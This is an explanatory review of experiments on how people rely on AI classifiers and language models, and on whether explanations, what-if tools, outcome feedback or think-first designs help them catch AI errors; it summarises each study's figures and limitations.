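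A what-if tool can't show whether the classifier's labels are correct. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested such tools on three tasks, with 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers for each. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The classifiers were simple linear models.

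Some participants saw the classifier's label with the most important features highlighted. Others could also change the defendant's details, or delete words from the biography, and see whether the label changed. Those who got help practised on five or six cases, with the correct answers, before everyone judged 20 new ones. Half of the new cases resembled the classifier's training data and half didn't. For example, a classifier trained only on defendants aged 25 or over had to label younger ones.

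| Accuracy without help from each other | People, familiar cases | Classifier, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Classifier, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The researchers expected people to be better at catching the classifier's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. People working with the classifier came closer to its accuracy on these cases but never clearly beat it. Compared with highlights alone, the what-if tool made no clear difference to people's accuracy or to how often they agreed with wrong labels. People who could explore found the help more useful in the two tasks about defendants. They took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

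Judging by the table, one reason for the lack of improvement may be that neither people nor the classifier could predict much about the younger defendants. A coin toss would have been right half the time in these tasks. Someone who rightly suspected that the classifier had misjudged a 20-year-old had little basis for a better prediction. Changing the age to 40 would show how the classifier labels a 40-year-old with the same record, but not whether either person would reoffend.

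Exploring may also have drawn people's attention to less useful features. In the release task, people who had used the what-if tool were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced their decisions, and less likely to mention previous convictions, which predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction reinforces people's biases. However, this was an exploratory analysis, and race was one of the better predictors in the reoffending data.

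Some people also didn't know what to test. In a pilot study, the 15 participants tended either to leave the tool alone or to play with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers added a demonstration video and reminders before the main experiment, but accuracy still didn't improve.

### Having a better answer than the classifier

Displays of similar examples have had better results. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked 33 staff at a US national laboratory to decide whether to follow a classifier's labels for leaves. The classifier was a linear model that chose among ten species and was right 71 percent of the time. Most versions of the interface showed related training examples beside each leaf, drawn from the predicted species and from similar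 species. The examples were shown either as photographs or as charts of the 14 measurements the classifier used.

Each person judged 216 leaves over two days and learned after each one whether the classifier had been right. People made good decisions more often and followed fewer wrong labels when they saw the examples than when they saw only the label. Photographs also made them less likely to reject correct labels. The photographs worked much better than the charts, although the charts showed what the classifier used. This suggests people mostly compared the leaves for themselves, as people probably did in the experiments with birds and Kannada digits.

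Participants could succeed by rejecting a wrong label, whereas a botanist would also have to name the right species. Everyone received feedback after every leaf, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the examples would have helped without it. The displays were fixed images, so participants couldn't choose the examples themselves.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, which counted an AI error as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's answer and also gave the right one. In one experiment, 100 people chose the missing piece of visual patterns. Twenty of them worked alone and solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles. The others saw an AI's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles. Some saw only the answer, while the rest also saw either an explanation by a language model, a heat map, or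 the AI's probability for each option.

All four kinds of help raised accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no reliable difference between them. People corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw probabilities and 16.2 percent when they saw the language model's explanations. With 20 people in each group, the differences in error correction could be due to chance.

The results were different for 80 people who answered law school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right 60 percent of the time.

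| Added to the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question, and even a bad argument may lead them to the right answer, but a written description of a visual pattern is probably harder to check. Each group again had only 20 people, and each person saw four AI errors. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

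Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. People may do better if they can check the AI's answer against something else. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made them more likely to follow its answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, although this result is based on only three such explanations.

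### When exploring makes people more willing to follow

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found that people who could explore a classifier's reasons questioned its answers less. The study's 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applications, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

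One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also use a dashboard with five tools, including feature importance, a counterfactual and a what-if editor. Three more groups had the same tools in a conversation. In one, a chatbot guided users through a fixed set of questions. In another, the chatbot also steered them towards the features behind their own first answer. In the last, GPT-4 answered questions that users asked in their own words.

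| | Recommendation only | Dashboard | Guided chat | Chat about the user's reasons | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ clearly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with fixed questions. The researchers also compared the three features each person considered most important with a calculated ranking of how much each feature affected the AI's output. People who used the language model matched this ranking less closely than the other groups with tools. But people were asked which features mattered to their own decision, so someone who understood the AI and disagreed with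 it would also have scored badly.

People with the dashboard or the fixed-question chatbots found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its recommendation. The two other measures of trust showed no clear difference. Trust also did not differ clearly between the dashboard and the chatbots, although the paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with a conversation.

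All four interfaces made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Only the guided chat clearly increased switching when the AI was right, but all four made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. This was worst with the language model, whose users kept their correct answers significantly less often than dashboard users. Final accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

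These percentages are rough because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations. The researchers also added the language model group after registering their study plan. What-if editing was one of five tools, so we can't tell from this study what it contributed.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand the AI better than they do. Consistent with this, people who rated their understanding and trust more highly tended to overrely more. The tools may also have been one-sided. They showed how the AI had reached its answer and what would change it, but no past cases where similar reasoning had led to a wrong decision. Users could therefore find plenty of support for the recommendation but little evidence against it.

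Even an explanation that people don't have to look for can raise their confidence without improving their decisions. In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last stage, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

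### Does outcome feedback make the difference?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments across many tasks and kinds of AI. They compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07). It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

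This is a demanding comparison. If people score 60 percent alone and 70 percent with an AI that scores 75 percent alone, the AI has helped them, but the combination still counts as a loss because the AI does better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October 2026 in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results, reports a similar result, with an average of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

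Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed Vaccaro's data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, revised August) and argue that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. By their count, only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, meaning they told participants the correct answer after each case.

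| Experiments | Number of results | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows compare explanations without and with feedback. Without feedback, explanations were associated with clearly worse results than the better of the person or the AI achieved alone. With feedback, results were better on average, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no gain. The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

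A plausible reason for such a difference is that an explanation can show users that a classifier relied on an applicant's debt, but they need to see outcomes to learn whether labels based on debt tend to be right. Yang's leaf experiment fits this idea, because people saw examples, got feedback after every leaf and made better decisions.

But the re-analysis is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to learn or participants who were more evenly matched with the AI. Berger's team repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes it less likely that a single obvious confounder explains the effects, but the 24 results in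 the last row come from at most ten studies, too few to rule out several confounders at once.

Feedback also has to arrive in time and contain a pattern people can learn. In three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when there were informative signals about when it was right. A guard may find out within minutes whether an alert was false, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether an applicant repays. A gallery of old cases with known outcomes could give the loan officer some of this feedback in an afternoon, although it would lack outcomes for applicants the bank rejected.

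### Making people think first

People can't learn much from an explanation they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then answered again. The suggestions came partly from a simulated AI and partly from a simple regression model, and were right for 11 of the 15 students.

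In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction. This was a harsh test, because the AI's suggestion matched their first answer and they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched.

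Reading quickly didn't seem to make people less accurate. Accuracy rose from 65.5 percent for first answers to 72.3 percent for final ones, and people who took less than two seconds over the final answer were right slightly more often than those who took over 20, though the slow decisions were probably harder. But people would have scored about 72 percent by accepting every suggestion.

Cognitive forcing designs try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One design asked people for their own answer first. According to Spillner and colleagues, the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

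Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results in other studies. Spillner and colleagues cite a large study by Green and Chen in which it improved decisions, and one by Fogliato's team in which people became less likely to agree with the AI, which isn't always an improvement. People can also become attached to their first answer. In the 27-person puzzle study, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale went with about 42 percent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Sticking with a confident answer is sensible if people are more confident when they are right, but a confident person who is wrong may reject good advice.

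Tim Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI" goes further. The AI would give evidence for and against each option the user is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. A loan officer inclined to reject an applicant would see the evidence for and against rejection. This could address the one-sidedness of the loan dashboard, and the officer would have no recommendation to copy. But the user has to weigh the evidence every time, including in the many cases where a good classifier would have been right.

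In the loan experiment, the chat about the user's own reasons borrowed from Miller's proposal. For example, if someone had based their first answer on income, the chatbot could suggest testing how income affected the AI's prediction. This chat did not clearly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary guided chat, but it was only a partial test of the proposal because participants still saw the AI's recommendation. The nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina are more encouraging. People learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation, although the AI in those experiments never made a mistake.

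Another option is to use the person's judgement only when the AI's confidence is low. Cohen and colleagues applied such a rule to the answers from the puzzle group that had seen probabilities. It accepted the AI's answer if the top option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The gain came entirely from following the AI more often when it was right (95.0 percent of the time instead of 75.8). It was slightly offset by a fall in the share of the AI's errors that ended in a correct answer, from 37.5 to 31.2 percent. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same people's answers, so it may work less well with new ones. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. If a classifier were confident about a bag of crisps, the rule would not use the guard's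 judgement.
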